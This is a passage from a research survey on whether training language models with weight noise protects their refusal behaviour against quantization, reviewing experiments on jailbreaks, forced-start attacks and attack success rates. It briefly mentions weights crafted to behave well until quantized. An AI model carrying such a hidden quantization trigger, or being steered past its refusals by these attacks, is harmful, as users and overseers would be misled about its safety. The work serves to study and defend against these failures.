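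The case for varying the noise scale is stronger for analog chips, because their noise changes over time. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025), Wang et al. note that matching the hardware's noise exactly may be impractical or even impossible. They therefore simulate changing noise conditions during training, which raised their robustness score on CIFAR-10 from 79.3% with conventional noise training to 97.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the score rose from 32.4% to 99.7%. The size of these gains may depend on how much the noise varied in the tests. A quantized model's rounding error is fixed, but a developer who is unsure which format will be used faces a similar problem during training.

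Large noise at the start of training can also prevent learning, and raising the noise gradually addresses this. Stutz and colleagues introduced bit errors only after the loss had fallen below a threshold, because some networks otherwise failed to converge. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) reports that increasing the noise linearly over several epochs improved the results. Ahn and Yoo start at a 6-bit setting and let training move towards 4 bits, so the noise becomes four times as large in any block that reaches 4 bits. Safety fine-tuning starts from a working model, so complete failure to learn is less likely and a short ramp should be enough.

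For a model that people will mostly run at 4 bits, a reasonable first attempt is to calculate the 4-bit noise scale from each row's range and increase the noise to that level over the first fifth or so of training. In the example with normally distributed weights, this gives 0.0028, about one and a half times the error in an ordinary group of 64 weights. That leaves some room for outliers and structured errors while staying below the 3-bit level. If an outlier sets the range of a long row, this method would add too much noise to every weight in the row, and calculating the scale for each group would be better.

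## Whether real rounding error affects refusal as random noise does

Noise that matches rounding error in size may still change refusal by a different amount. Researchers can check this with matched perturbations.

*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) studied general performance by treating quantization as one perturbation among many. According to Kaya's summary, real and artificial errors of equal norm had similar effects in some model families but not in others.

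Early work on safety tested only random perturbations. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" around the weights of popular open models, within which random perturbations leave safety roughly unchanged. Capability, however, is highest at the original weights and declines gradually as the perturbation grows. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a basin for Qwen2.5-7B, which kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench with Gaussian noise of scale 0.003 on its weights. This exceeds the 0.0018 that matched 4-bit rounding in the 64-weight example, although Qwen's weights may have a different spread.

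These results are averages over many random draws, whereas a quantizer applies a single error, so they don't establish that 4-bit rounding is harmless to refusal.

### Label churn and the 8-bit null

Kaya's November 2026 experiments are the most detailed comparison of how rounding error and random noise affect refusal. Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, mainly with 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization in groups of 64 weights. Kaya gave each original model and its quantized copies the same prompts and always took the most probable next token. In the two models where Kaya measured it, the rounding error of a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the matrix's norm, as the step-size rule predicts.

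Churn is the share of prompts on which the judge's label changes after quantization, for instance from refusing to complying. It is a poor measure of quantization's effect because labels change even when quantization does almost nothing.

The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same likelihood to a set of reference replies as the originals did. Yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of their own replies matched the original's token for token, and the label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, so the software did not cause these differences. The rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and every interval for the change included zero.

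Kaya's explanation is that many replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying. If two early tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can change which one ranks higher, and the reply then continues from a different word. Some replies become compliant and others become refusals, so the changes largely cancel.

Counting the changes in each direction separates churn from a real shift:

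| 4-bit copy and setting | Prompts | Only the original complied | Only the copy complied | Churn | Net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | 562 | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | 562 | 33 | 68 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 400 | 54 | 13 | 16.8% | −10.3 |

Churn was similar in all three rows, but the net shifts were very different. In the first row, 4-bit rounding appeared to make 52 requests dangerous, but another 52 changed the other way, so counting only the first group would suggest harm where there was no net shift. Two sampled runs of the unquantized Llama disagreed on 18.9% of these prompts, so ordinary sampling causes about as much churn.

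Kaya therefore reports the net shift for each 4-bit copy next to the shift for the 8-bit copy, which serves as a null because its rate should stay about the same. Individual decisions can still change in an 8-bit copy. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that in the llama.cpp engine, where restarting changed no decisions, 8-bit copies of two decision models changed 21 decisions in one and 25 in the other, about 1% of the total. In another engine, vLLM, a restart alone could change about 20 decisions.

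Social bias, like refusal, can change in many individual responses while the average stays stable. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. The switches happened mostly where the model was uncertain.

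### Two shifts in opposite directions

The first of Kaya's two main tests used a forced start. Each model received a harmful request with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and had to continue it. This tests how easily a model can be kept from refusing once a reply has begun to comply. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests before quantization and 24.2% after, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The other two models did not change significantly.

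Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which model had written each one. Weighted to represent all the prompts, these labels showed a much larger shift for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

In the second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the requests before quantization and 34.8% after it. The rate for its 8-bit copy was only 1.3 points lower than before quantization. Kaya had seen the effect on 200 other prompts and predicted its direction on these 400, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

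The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm, although this comparison was exploratory. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the same requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%.

General damage from quantization doesn't explain these shifts either. In all three models, MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered the likelihood of the reference replies more than any other format. It shifted Qwen2.5-3B by only −0.7 points under a forced start but Llama by −16.0 points on jailbreaks.

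### Shuffled, reversed and rescaled errors

To test whether the pattern of the rounding error mattered, Kaya calculated the error $E$ for every quantized weight matrix $W$ and built ordinary 16-bit models with altered versions of $E$ added to the weights. Adding the unaltered $E$ gave shifts of +4.8 and −10.7 points, close to those of the real 4-bit copies, so the shifts come from the weights and not from the software that runs quantized models.

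Kaya altered the rounding error in three ways. Reversing it, which gives $W - E$, moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction. Shuffling reassigns the errors among the weights within each group of 64. The Gaussian version replaces the errors with Gaussian random numbers, scaled so that each row has the same total error as before. Kaya also halved and doubled the real error. The table gives each model's shift in points, in the setting where quantization had changed its behaviour.

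| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mean of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

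On average, the random errors hardly changed how often the models complied, so a general tendency to comply more, or less, whenever their weights are disturbed does not explain the shifts from rounding. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift. Neither reversed result is significant alone, but the difference between the real and reversed errors is clear in both models. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

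Compliance also changed almost in proportion to the error, rising 4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and falling 7.2 for Llama. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed the likelihood of the reference replies, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss such a shift.

Results varied among the other 4-bit quantizers. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points, much like round-to-nearest, but Llama by only +1.0. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, with estimates of −1.2 and +2.5. Its slightly larger file doesn't explain this, because round-to-nearest in groups of 32 uses the same 5.0 bits per weight and still shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1. GPTQ shifted Llama by −5.2 points, and its Qwen2.5-3B build was too damaged to test.

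Kaya also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in the activations, and in both models real rounding error moved the activations along this direction as expected. But in Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian error and MXFP4 moved them nearly as far without making the model more compliant, so measuring this movement can't replace reading the replies.

The evidence is limited to three small models that gave one reply per prompt. Kaya ran the full set of altered errors only in the two cases where a shift had appeared, with six random draws in each. Kaya tested Qwen3-4B, which hadn't shifted under a forced start, with four altered errors in that condition, and all four results were within 1.1 points of the original. Kaya was also the only human annotator and labelled only forced-start replies, so the Llama result on jailbreaks depends on automated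 judges, though a second judge, Llama Guard, did find a drop of 7.2 points.

### What this means for noise training

Testing a model with random noise can't replace testing the quantized model. A developer who added noise to these models many times and averaged the results would have predicted almost no change in refusal from 4-bit rounding, and would have been wrong by about 6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 9 for Llama.

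It doesn't follow that training with noise is useless, because the average effect of noise says little about how fragile a model is. Suppose $g_i$ is the gradient of the refusal margin on prompt $i$. Adding $a$ times the rounding error changes that margin by about $a\,g_i^\top E$. If margins are spread fairly evenly around zero, the compliance rate changes by roughly

$$-a\,\rho\;\overline{g^\top E},$$

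where $\rho$ is the density of prompts with margins near zero and the bar denotes an average over prompts. This expression is proportional to $a$ and changes sign with it, which is close to what Kaya found. For random noise with mean zero, it averages to zero over many draws whether the gradients are large or small. A fragile model and a robust one would both have an average near zero, but individual draws would move the fragile model further.

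Noise training penalises the squared size of these movements, so the penalty remains even when the movements cancel in the average. If training halved every $g_i$ without changing its direction, Llama's slope would shrink from −7.2 to about −3.6 points per unit of error. Training could also widen the margins and leave fewer prompts near zero, which would lower $\rho$. Either change would reduce the effect of a specific rounding error, even one that training had never included.

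The main uncertainty is whether training would make refusal less sensitive in the directions in which rounding moves the weights. Random noise covers all directions equally, and a short fine-tuning run might shrink the gradients mostly in directions that don't matter for a given quantizer. This is a serious problem only if rounding error differs systematically from a random draw.

Kaya's experiments don't settle that point. They compare the real error with the average of the random errors, but any single random error can also have a large effect, and reversing or doubling that error would presumably reverse or double its effect. Llama's six random shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real shift is only 1.8 standard deviations from their mean, so a random error could plausibly have produced it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation is about 2 points and the real shift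 is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, which is more unusual, but six draws estimate the spread only roughly.

The other quantizers provide some evidence of a systematic difference. Three round-to-nearest variants and AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4 to 8 points in the same direction, while none of the six random errors shifted it by more than 3. However, two of these variants share most of their quantized weights, so they aren't independent. Q4_K_M and MXFP4 also didn't show the effect. The shuffled errors shifted Llama by an average of −4.8 points, and the Gaussian errors by +2.5. Shuffling preserves the average error within each group of weights, but Gaussian noise doesn't, so these group averages may contribute to Llama's shift, though three draws of each kind are too few to tell.

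An attacker can also choose a model's weights so that the model behaves well until someone quantizes it, and random noise does not represent the rounding error in that case.

Kaya's models had ordinary safety training, so the experiments don't show whether noise training helps. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model, one with weight noise and one without, and add the real rounding error to each, scaled to several sizes. If refusal changed less in the noise-trained copy as the error grew, that would support the method, even if the effect of random errors on refusal still averaged to zero in both copies.

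### Tests of the normal curve

If quantization acts like Gaussian noise, the margin model predicts that a decision with margin $m$ flips with probability $\Phi(-|m|/s)$, where $s$ is the typical change in margin. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this prediction on reward models in *The Vulnerability Window*. A reward model's margin is the difference between its scores for two replies, and the decision flips if quantization changes which reply scores higher.

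Quantizing eight reward models to 4 bits flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of their decisions on 2,985 pairs of replies. In one 4-bit copy of a Llama-based model, 119 decisions changed, but 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

Shewale and colleagues estimated $s$ on half of the pairs and predicted the flips on the other half. They also tested three generative judges, chat models that choose the better reply by answering "A" or "B". The table shows four of the results.

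| Model and 4-bit quantizer | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B reward model, round-to-nearest | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model, NF4 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B reward model, NF4 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as a judge, round-to-nearest | 23.6% | 37.6% |

For reward models, the observed flips followed the general shape of the normal curve, but the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and quantizer. For generative judges, it predicted too few in two of six cases. These judges sometimes flipped decisions with margins of three to five times $s$, where Gaussian noise would flip at most about one in 740. The judge results are more relevant to refusal than the reward model results, because refusals and judges' decisions both depend on which tokens a chat model assigns higher probability.

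This test is also fairly generous to the noise model, because Shewale and colleagues took $s$ from the margin changes that each quantizer caused. They tested the shape of the curve, but not whether random weight noise of matching size would produce the same $s$. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) made that comparison for refusal, using the margin at the first token of the reply. According to Kaya, it found that real 4-bit error caused more flips than random weight noise predicted, and that the refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model.

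The underprediction suggests that noise matched only to the size of the rounding error may be too small to protect refusal, which is a reason to train with somewhat more. Encouragingly, the margin model correctly identifies which refusals are at risk. Shewale and colleagues also found that smaller margins in reward models strongly indicated which decisions would flip. The Gaussian formula did not improve on ranking by margin, and it predicted the number of flips on similar data less accurately than measuring flips on a few hundred examples did.

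Margins may also explain why quantization often leaves the refusal of openly harmful requests intact. *QuantiBias* (2026) found this pattern in models whose open-ended answers became more biased at lower precision. It suggests, but doesn't claim to prove, that alignment training gives plain refusals wide margins. If every margin were at least four times the typical change, Gaussian noise would flip no more than about 0.003% of them. Kaya's results fit this account reasonably well, since the 4-bit copies shifted by between −2.0 and +2.7 points on plain harmful requests without a forced start. A developer who trains with noise only on such requests may therefore be protecting refusals that were already fairly safe, and should also include jailbreaks and forced starts.

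Quantization might also change margins in a way that isn't noise at all. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied sixteen models and, as Kaya summarises the work, found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision model, describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. A linear change can be written as

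$$m' = c\,m + b,$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. It does leave the decision more exposed to any constant shift $b$ or remaining noise. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = -0.5$, a refusal margin of 0.6 becomes −0.02 and flips, while a margin of 5 becomes 3.5 and survives. To first order, zero-mean weight noise produces neither the shrinkage nor the shift on average, but noise training could still help by making margins wider to begin with.

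Shewale and colleagues found some shrinkage in their reward models too. In the smallest one, round-to-nearest quantization reduced margins by about 41%. But adding shrinkage and a constant shift to the noise model improved predictions on new pairs in only 17 of 30 cases, so the expanded model isn't clearly better, at least for reward models.

Random noise is a better stand-in for quantization when the decisions are ordinary next-token predictions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For a given overall change in the model's predictions, compression moved the margin between the two most probable tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as Gaussian weight noise did. Compression also reduced close margins about as often as it increased them.

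This doesn't conflict with Kaya's findings. Almeida Felicio matched perturbations by how much they changed the model's predictions, not by the size of the weight error, and errors of the same size can change predictions by different amounts. In Kaya's Llama experiments, random errors reduced the likelihood of the reference replies by more than 1.5 times as much as rounding errors of the same size. The token predictions also come from many different contexts, where increases and decreases can cancel out. Refusals of similar requests may share much of their mechanism, so one rounding error can shift many of them in the same direction.

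Different quantizers tend to make their largest errors on the same texts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on ordinary web text and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. Much of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from the model and the text rather than the particular quantizer. If the same is true of refusal, training that makes the model less sensitive to weight changes on vulnerable prompts could help with several quantizers, even when they push refusal in different directions.

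## Whether noise training preserves general capability after quantization

The closest tests of noise training on language models measure perplexity and accuracy on ordinary tasks, not refusal. They still test part of the mechanism, because researchers fine-tuned the models with random noise and then applied several real quantizers.

### Noise on the most sensitive weights

Wang and Yang's Noise Perturbation Fine-tuning (NPFT) is based on the observation that a few weights cause much of the damage from rounding. Keeping the most sensitive 0.5% at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 bits recovers most of the lost performance, but mixing precisions slows the model down. In one test with OPT-1.3B, an older open model, text generation took about 9% longer. NPFT is meant to make the sensitive weights robust enough to round like the rest.

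1. Run 128 passages of web text through the model and square the gradient of the loss for each weight, as an estimate of curvature.
2. Select the weights with the highest values, 0.5% of them in OPT models and 0.05% in Llama 2-7B.
3. Add random noise $z$ to the selected weights in the frozen matrix $W$.
4. Train a low-rank adapter $BA$ on both a noisy and a clean loss, $L(W + z + BA) + 0.5\,L(W + BA)$.
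5. Merge the adapter into the model and quantize the result.

The usual justification is that noise penalises the trace of the Hessian. Wang and Yang add that the selected weights dominate the trace, since each is typically more than 100 times as sensitive as the others. That ratio may not be enough for them to dominate. At exactly 100 times, the selected weights would account for about a third of the trace if they made up 0.5% of all weights, and only about 5% if they made up 0.05%.

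The table gives perplexity, where lower is better. C4, the source of the training passages, is web text, and WikiText is Wikipedia articles. SqueezeLLM is a quantizer that spaces its stored values unevenly to fit the sensitive weights.

| Model and quantizer | C4, original | C4, NPFT | WikiText, original | WikiText, NPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, unquantized | 14.72 | not reported | 14.62 | not reported |
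| Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | 24.68 | 21.74 | 48.19 | 36.30 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 16.97 | 15.57 | 15.47 | 15.50 |
| SqueezeLLM, 4 bits | 15.01 | 14.87 | 14.94 | 14.77 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 21.63 | 19.82 | 20.97 | 20.71 |
| Llama 2-7B, unquantized | 6.97 | not reported | 5.47 | not reported |
| Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | 7.72 | 7.42 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 7.42 | 7.40 | 5.90 | 5.94 |
| SqueezeLLM, 4 bits | 7.12 | 7.08 | 5.62 | 5.60 |
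| Round-to-nearest, 3 bits | 404.45 | 224.39 | 542.86 | 320.64 |

NPFT lowered C4 perplexity under all three quantizers, which is some evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one rounding procedure. But the gain was much smaller with better quantizers. For OPT-1.3B at 4 bits, perplexity fell by 2.94 points with round-to-nearest, 1.40 with GPTQ and 0.14 with SqueezeLLM, which already reduces the error on sensitive weights. Wang and Yang did not apply AWQ to a model trained with NPFT.

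At 3 bits, round-to-nearest left both models unusable with or without NPFT. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was infinite either way, and Llama's was still 224 with NPFT, down from 404 without it. At 4 bits on Llama 2-7B, round-to-nearest with NPFT matches GPTQ on C4, where both reach 7.42, but trails it on WikiText, at 6.08 against 5.90. Wang and Yang's claim that NPFT brings round-to-nearest level with GPTQ there is therefore true on C4 but not on WikiText.

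Accuracy on ordinary tasks also rose, but less consistently than the paper claims. With 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization, OPT-1.3B's score on a test of choosing story endings rose from 59.13% to 63.40%, compared with 70.78% without quantization. With 3-bit GPTQ, its score on a test of everyday physics fell from 68.34% to 68.01%.

One NPFT training run works for several bit widths and took about an hour for Llama 2-7B. EfficientQAT, which applies the actual rounding during training, took 4.8 hours for each bit width. It reached a lower WikiText perplexity, 5.53 at 4 bits and 5.81 at 3 bits, compared with 5.60 and 6.12 for NPFT with SqueezeLLM. However, EfficientQAT also used far more training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

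### How much noise NPFT used, and whether the noise helped

It is unclear how much noise Wang and Yang used, because their derivation and pseudocode disagree. The derivation follows the step-size rule, with uniform noise of up to half a step in either direction. The pseudocode draws noise as wide as the gap between the smallest and largest weights in a channel (one row or column of the weight matrix). At 4 bits that gap contains 15 steps, so the noise is 15 times as large. In the earlier 64-weight example, the noise scale is 0.0018 under the derivation and 0.027 under the pseudocode, which is larger than the typical weight.

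The difference matters because NPFT is meant to disturb only a small fraction of the weights. Half-step noise on 0.5% of the weights has about 7% of the norm of the error from rounding all the weights to 4 bits, while full-range noise on the same 0.5% has about the same norm as that error. Taken literally, the pseudocode also adds noise to every weight in any channel that contains a sensitive weight.

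The paper is also unclear about when the noise is sampled. Wang and Yang first describe an independent draw at every step, but then describe sampling at the start of each epoch, or pass through the data. They trained Llama 2-7B for three epochs, so the second reading would mean only three noise patterns. The model might then adapt to those patterns, as the image classifiers trained on one fixed set of bit errors did. The paper links to no code that could settle these questions.

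The reported results also contain a smaller error. The text gives a C4 gain of 3.69 points for OPT-1.3B with 4-bit round-to-nearest, but the gain calculated from the table is 2.94. A figure caption gives the gain as "over 2.9", so the table is probably right.

A bigger problem is that Wang and Yang's tables don't include a model fine-tuned on the same text without noise, so the gains could come partly from the extra training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) followed the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the damage from quantization depended on the learning rate and its interaction with other settings. Fine-tuning without noise could therefore also make a model easier or harder to quantize. Without the unquantized model's perplexity after NPFT, readers also can't tell whether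 the model became more robust to quantization or just better at predicting C4.

GPTQ's results on OPT-1.3B fit the second explanation, because C4 perplexity fell by 1.40 while WikiText perplexity hardly changed. The round-to-nearest results fit it less well. WikiText perplexity was almost the same whether Wang and Yang used WikiText (36.33) or C4 (36.30) for NPFT, so familiarity with the test text can't explain that gain.

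The comparison of noise types in the NPFT paper comes closest to a control. One variant calculated the noise range along input channels instead of output channels, which the paper describes as a poor match for real quantization. C4 perplexity was 24.48, barely better than the 24.68 without NPFT, so well-matched noise seems to matter there. On WikiText, the poorly matched noise still lowered perplexity from 48.19 to 38.42, about four fifths of the full gain, so extra training may explain much of that improvement. The noise distribution mattered less than the channel direction. Gaussian noise gave 22.09 on C4 and 35.37 on WikiText, close to the results for uniform noise.

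### Noise on the less sensitive weights

*GIFT-SW* (Zhelnin, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the opposite arrangement. It trained only the 128 most sensitive columns of each weight matrix and added Gaussian noise to the others, which stayed frozen. The sensitive columns got no noise because even small disturbances there can badly damage a model. The noise had a standard deviation of half a quantization step, about 1.7 times that of real rounding error.

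Unlike Wang and Yang, they ran the same fine-tuning with and without noise, but they compared the models before quantization. Adding noise raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests from 73.16% to 73.33% for Llama 2-7B, from 74.80% to 75.93% for Llama 2-13B and from 75.45% to 76.37% for Llama 3-8B. When they trained every weight and added noise to the whole matrix, as in the basic loop for weight-noise training, accuracy fell slightly for both Llama 2 models and rose by 0.19 points for Llama 3-8B. Noise of about the right size for 4-bit rounding therefore lowered the unquantized models' accuracy only slightly, if at all.

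They also tested Llama 2-7B with a quantizer that keeps the sensitive columns at full precision and applies GPTQ to the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Order of training and quantization | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with noise, then quantize | 73.15 | 70.24 | 47.08 |
| Quantize, then train without noise | 72.82 | 71.06 | 59.82 |
| Quantize, then train with noise | 72.53 | 71.00 | 61.09 |

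A developer who publishes weights for other people to quantize can use only the first order, training with noise and then quantizing. This order did best at 4 bits, by a third of a point, but much worse than the others at 2 bits. Zhelnin and colleagues did not test a model trained without noise and then quantized, so the 4-bit advantage could come from the noise, the order or both. They could not confirm that noise makes a model more robust to later quantization.

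Part of the difficulty is that 4-bit quantization does little damage for noise training to prevent. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares trained models with copies whose weights are random. Quantization caused nearly the same error in the weights of both, but the resulting error in the hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) was 5.5 times as large in the random copies. Ordinary pretraining thus already makes a model considerably more resistant to rounding, and noise training has to improve on that.

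### Noise on attention scores

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with and without noise. They added the noise to the attention scores rather than the weights, so their experiment tests a related mechanism.

A function called softmax turns a token's attention scores into shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that add up to 1. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, describes how much the shares change when the scores do. The size of this matrix is

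$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i^3 + \Big(\sum_i p_i^2\Big)^2}.$$

The size is 0 if all the attention goes to one token, because a small change in the scores then has almost no effect. It is 0.5 if two tokens share the attention equally, and about 0.1 if 100 tokens do. Pandey and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to half this size, averaged over the batch and attention heads, and update it every 100 steps.

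Across 24 combinations of model, quantizer and bit width, noise training lowered WikiText perplexity in 15, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one. Four of the eight increases were for Llama under SpinQuant, a quantizer that rotates weights and activations to spread out extreme values before rounding. With 4-bit weights and activations, for example, perplexity rose from 10.72 to 11.18. At the same precision under GPTQ, it rose from 454 to 496, but that model was already unusable without the noise.

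Average accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 combinations, but some of that gain comes from better fine-tuning rather than greater robustness. Comparing 4-bit weights with a milder setting helps separate the two effects. The milder setting uses 8-bit weights for AWQ and GPTQ and 6-bit weights for SpinQuant. Activations are 8-bit throughout. The figures below are average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks.

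| Model and quantizer | No noise, milder | No noise, 4-bit | Noise, milder | Noise, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AWQ | 66.62 | 66.65 | 67.55 | 67.35 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 66.69 | 64.81 | 67.25 | 66.36 |
| Llama, SpinQuant | 65.95 | 64.48 | 66.72 | 65.17 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 67.84 | 67.80 | 68.38 | 67.48 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | 67.55 | 66.65 | 67.61 | 66.11 |
| Qwen, SpinQuant | 67.66 | 67.35 | 67.45 | 65.66 |

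At 4 bits, Llama trained with noise was more accurate than the control under every quantizer, but under AWQ and SpinQuant its lead was at least as large in the milder setting. Noise reduced Llama's loss from coarser weights only under GPTQ, from 1.88 points to 0.89. Qwen trained with noise lost more accuracy than the control under all three quantizers. Many of these differences are under a point and could be chance, and the results give little evidence that noise made accuracy more robust to 4-bit weights.

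The paper's summary table omits one of the Qwen losses. In the detailed results, accuracy for AWQ with 4-bit weights falls from 67.80% to 67.48%, but the summary table repeats the 8-bit figures, a rise from 67.84% to 68.38%.

The effect was much larger on SigLIP, a vision model. With 4-bit weights and activations, noise training raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 51.2% to 60.1% under one quantizer and from 32.5% to 69.8% under another. Pandey and colleagues also varied the noise strength on this model, this time simulating quantization during training. Accuracy was 30.31% without noise, 31.37% at the standard strength and 27.69% at 100 times that strength, so too much noise was worse than none. These results are weak evidence about how much noise to add to a language model's weights.

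### Why stable perplexity doesn't establish stable refusal

Perplexity can improve while accuracy falls, even when both are used to measure general capability. For Qwen under GPTQ with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Pandey and colleagues' noise improved perplexity from 14.13 to 12.21 but lowered accuracy by half a point. Perplexity is a weaker guide to refusal than to accuracy on these benchmarks, because refusal can depend on the first few tokens of replies to a narrow class of prompts.

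Suppose one in every thousand tokens in a test text began a refusal, and quantization cut the model's probability for that token from 90% to 10%. The average loss would rise by about 0.0022, and a perplexity of 6.97 would become 6.985. C4 and WikiText contain hardly any harmful requests followed by refusals, so even this small increase would not appear. This is how Kadadekar could find builds whose quality scores stayed stable while they refused much less often.

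The training in these experiments also doesn't target refusal. NPFT selects weights by their gradients on web text, and the weights that matter most for predicting web text may not be the ones refusal depends on. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) finds that safety fine-tuning in widely used open models is brittle under noise, as is fine-tuning on mathematics. Behaviour learned late in training may therefore need its own protection, even in a model whose general language ability withstands quantization well.

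Applying NPFT unchanged to a safety-tuned model could weaken refusal even before quantization. NPFT trains on 128 passages of web text, and in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a similar number of harmless examples (100) undid much of the refusal training. A developer adapting the method should select weights by their gradients on the refusal loss and include harmful requests, paired with refusals, in both the noisy and the clean loss.

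## Experiments on refusal under noise and real quantizers

*Aligned but Fragile* applies the smoothed loss to refusal and then measures refusal in quantized copies. The experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Each model received 100 steps of ordinary gradient training on 800 examples from the safety dataset CB-Safety, then ten zeroth-order steps, which estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss from pairs of loss values. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* tests how finished models respond to noise in their activations. Neither paper trains refusal by backpropagating through noisy weights and then applies several quantizers, so their evidence on weight-noise training is indirect.

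### Llama before any extra training

*Aligned but Fragile* uses harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and judges the replies with HarmBench's own classifier, Llama Guard 3, and a search for stock refusal phrases that counts any reply without one as a successful attack. The paper labels the phrase search "AdvBench", but applies it to replies to the same HarmBench requests. Because all three methods judge the same replies, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between three separate tests.

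The table shows attack success rates in percent for the untreated Llama model.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9.03 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) | 13.86 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.43 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
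| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.89 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.75 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits nearly doubled the HarmBench rate while raising perplexity by only 0.75. Weight noise at level 1 raised perplexity almost three times as much but had a smaller effect on refusal.

The paper describes the noise as absolute but never converts its levels into weight units. Level 1 can't mean a standard deviation of 1, because typical weights are around 0.02 and noise fifty times as large would destroy the model. If the levels are in thousandths, the noise would be between 0.001 and 0.002, close to the 0.0018 that matched 4-bit rounding in the 64-weight example, but this is a guess.

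Perplexity lets us compare noise and rounding without knowing the units. Its logarithm is the average loss per token, which the three noise levels raised by 0.230, 0.517 and 0.918. These increases are in the ratio 1 : 2.24 : 3.99, almost exactly proportional to the squares of the noise levels, as the curvature formula predicts. The 4-bit weights raised the loss by 0.087, which corresponds to a noise level of about 0.6.

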